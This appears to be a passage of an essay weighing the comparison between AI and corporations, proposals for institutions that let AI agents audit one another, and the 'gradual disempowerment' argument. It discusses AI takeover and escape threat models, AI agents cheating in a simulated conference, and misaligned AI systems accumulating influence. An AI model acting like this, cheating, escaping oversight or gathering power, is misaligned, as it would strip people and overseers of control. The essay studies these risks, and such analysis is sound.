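3. There is no good reason to expect a superintelligence to behave this way. Technologists imagine that it would because they behave this way themselves.
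4. So we should worry about corporations instead.

Chiang calls the ability to step back and question one's own behaviour *insight*, and says that companies without it need oversight from governments. One of his examples is Facebook, which could have sold a version without advertisements but chose not to. (Its owner began selling one in Europe in 2023, after courts and regulators there had restricted its use of personal data. This rather supports Chiang's point about oversight.)

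Replying in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), Scott Alexander agrees that the resemblance is real and thinks he can explain it. Evolution, capitalism and politics optimise for offspring, money and votes, and each neglects whatever doesn't contribute to its target. Everyone at Facebook knows that people enjoy seeing their friends in person, but the company has no incentive to act on this. Alexander objects that a resemblance to something real can't show that AI is harmless. A fusion power station would resemble a star, but nobody concludes from this that stars are the real fusion power stations and that we will never build one.

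He also rejects Chiang's explanation of where the fear comes from, because Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote about the danger before Silicon Valley took an interest in it. In 1965, before the founders of Google and Facebook were born, Good was already wondering whether an ultraintelligent machine would be docile.

Some of Alexander's readers objected that Chiang was attacking capitalism, not defending AI. That is true of most of the essay, but Chiang also says that fears of superintelligence, though probably sincere, don't reflect a real threat. He argues mainly that the idea of superintelligence is so vague that we could just as well imagine a benevolent genie, or a mathematician that does nothing but prove theorems. One commenter replied that even the mathematician might want the atoms in our bodies, to build itself a bigger brain and prove better theorems.

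I think Chiang's comparison is a better argument for worrying about AI than against it. He says society has failed to teach corporations ethics. Yet corporations consist of people who mostly know right from wrong, and governments can fine corporations or break them up. If we cannot control even corporations, we have less reason to expect to control a machine that has no human staff and may be much cleverer than its regulators.

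According to Yudkowsky, anyone who says that corporations are "the real danger" without first arguing that superintelligence is harmless or unlikely is changing the subject. Chiang did later argue that superintelligence was unlikely. Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* describes an article in which he found an intelligence explosion less plausible the more closely he examined its assumptions. If he is right, it makes sense to worry about corporations first, but because of his argument about self-improvement, not because corporations resemble AI. The two worries also overlap because, as another of Alexander's readers pointed out, the organisations most likely to build a very powerful AI are companies that want to make money.

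### Courts and auditors for AI agents

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas take the comparison as advice on how to make AI safe. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Intelligence has always come from many minds interacting, and AI will develop as an enormous population of agents working with people and with one another.
2. Large human societies depend on institutions such as courts and markets, and not just on the virtue of their members.
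3. So the safety of AI will depend largely on building institutions for AI agents.

Evans and colleagues call this *institutional alignment*. They contrast it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give answers they prefer. They compare this method to a parent correcting a child, and say it cannot work for billions of agents. A courtroom instead relies on defined roles for a judge, attorneys and a jury, which different people can fill.

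They want AI systems to check one another in much the same way. A labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring software for discrimination, and a court's AI might examine whether another branch of government was using AI constitutionally. They warn that otherwise financial regulators will be sending business graduates with spreadsheets to investigate collusion between AI trading systems.

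Weyl gives people a larger part in the checking than Evans and his co-authors do, who also want people to stay involved but whose auditors are mostly machines. The Harvard Gazette reports Weyl's view that digital systems become dangerous when we separate them from people, because they then lack the feedback that would keep them stable. He praised Polis, a tool used in Taiwan that groups people's posts by opinion and shows where apparently opposed groups agree.

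The simulated conference at which AI agents cheated supports the case for institutions, because the agents who objected could not punish the others. But how well a court works also depends on the people in it. A judge has a salary, a reputation and her liberty to lose, and most witnesses are at least uneasy about lying under oath. Courts can deal with some liars because most people tell the truth most of the time. Institutions for AI agents would probably also depend on the agents' own values, so they would supplement training rather than replace it.

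The auditors also need to make different mistakes from the systems they audit. If the labour department and the company both use copies of one model, the auditor may miss the bias it is meant to find because it shares that bias. Averaging people's guesses fails for the same reason when they all learned from one wrong textbook.

The first premise is the most vulnerable to Yudkowsky's warnings. Institutions that balance one power against another work best when the powers are roughly equal. Evans and his co-authors think the idea of a single dominant mind is "almost certainly wrong", but their evidence concerns how intelligence has grown so far. If one AI got far ahead of everything else, a court might rule against it and find nobody able to enforce the ruling.

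### What depends on people

All our experience of markets, companies and courts comes from ones that people run. Yudkowsky grants that tobacco companies have sometimes behaved like psychopaths towards outsiders, but says their employees might still object to being turned into paperclips, as happens to everyone in a well-known thought experiment about AI. The threat of prison also restrains executives. An executive who had a rival company's chief executive murdered would personally risk prison, while much of the benefit would go to the company.

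Employees also leak secrets. A paralegal copied thousands of pages of the tobacco company Brown & Williamson's secret documents at work, and in 1994 they reached journalists and researchers. Governments have the same difficulty on a larger scale. In August 1991 the leaders of a coup in Moscow planned to storm the Russian parliament, but officers of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to take part, and the coup soon collapsed.

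This protection often fails, since people have also crewed slave ships and guarded death camps. But a ruler who needs thousands of people to obey him at least has to consider whether they will. If AI systems did the work of soldiers and police, he would only have to worry about whoever controlled those systems.

People are also safer because institutions need them. A factory owner wants workers who are healthy enough to turn up and educated enough to read instructions, and a state wants taxpayers. Human staff also work slowly, which gives regulators time to react. Other safeguards might survive automation. Double-entry bookkeeping, for instance, should work whether people or machines keep the books.

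### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and his colleagues, builds on this need for people. It argues that institutions serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions cannot function without human labour and thought. If AI supplied both more cheaply, institutions would lose a reason to look after people. Votes and purchases might then become less effective as well.

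In the economy, people would lose their wages and their part in business decisions. The state could fund itself with revenue from AI, so it would have less reason to listen to its citizens, as already happens in some countries funded by oil. In culture, ways of life that left people unable to work have tended to die out until now, but they could spread freely once nobody needed to work. Each change would reinforce the others, for example when automated companies used their wealth to influence laws, and none of this would require an AI to seize power or even aim to.

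The oil comparison is suggestive but not conclusive. Norway has stayed democratic and generous to its citizens despite its oil, perhaps because it was a democracy long before it found any. But Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals and army.

Some critics expect AI to leave power with a few people rather than with nobody. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that wages could disappear, but argues that people would still own the capital. If AI systems earned no wages, all income would go to the owners of capital. If they did earn wages, these might fall to the cost of the hardware, as in Shulman's account of copied minds, or governments could tax them heavily. Another objection is that it is unclear how the leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies could lose control if truthful AI advisers were warning them about it. These leaders are few enough to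 negotiate, and cooperation would be easier because they would deal with one another repeatedly. The critique's guess is that well-aligned AI leaving everybody powerless is about ten times less likely than AI causing an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe through misalignment.

For someone with no income and no political influence, it may matter little whether machines or a dozen billionaires hold power. The difference matters more for prevention, because measures such as wider ownership of capital can guard against a concentration of power among a few people but would do little against an AI that had escaped everyone's control.

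The discussion of the paper was partly about what ownership is worth. One commenter wanted a plausible story in which shareholders lose their purchasing power and no politician wins votes by promising to feed people instead of building gold statues of AI gods. A co-author replied that he expected AI rights to be the first weak point. If the law let an AI own property, the income from its work would no longer have to go to people. He also admitted that he had very little idea what the companies he owned shares in were doing.

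Advice from an honest AI would help only people who wanted it. Another commenter suggested a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", by which an AI that satisfies foolish people's preferences will not make them wise. A man who didn't want to question his beliefs could have an assistant that never made him.

Even then, people might not lose everything. In a passage quoted in the same discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano supposes that AI systems with bad aims hold 1 per cent of the world's resources and people hold the other 99. The AI systems spend everything on influencing the distant future, while people spend only a tenth of what they have. The AI systems' share of that influence is

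1/(1 + 9.9) ≈ 9 per cent

That is much more than 1 per cent, but it happens only once, and people who plan ahead keep the rest. The calculation is less comforting if the AI systems can invest what they gain and steadily increase their share of the resources.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. He says they include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as protest and political conflict. Dafoe said technology opens a door and competition forces us through it. Jedlička prefers the historian Alex Roland's version, in which people decide whether to go through. He thinks the expectation of powerful AI could itself cause upheaval long before the technology arrives, much as the belief that a bank will fail can start a run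 that ruins it.

This is a fair criticism, because people have rarely given up their livelihoods quietly. But many forms of opposition work only while the people involved are needed. Dockers can close a port by striking, but they lose that power once machines have replaced them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that a slow decline would give people time to understand the problem and respond. If Kulveit and his colleagues are right, people would also have less power to respond with each year they waited.
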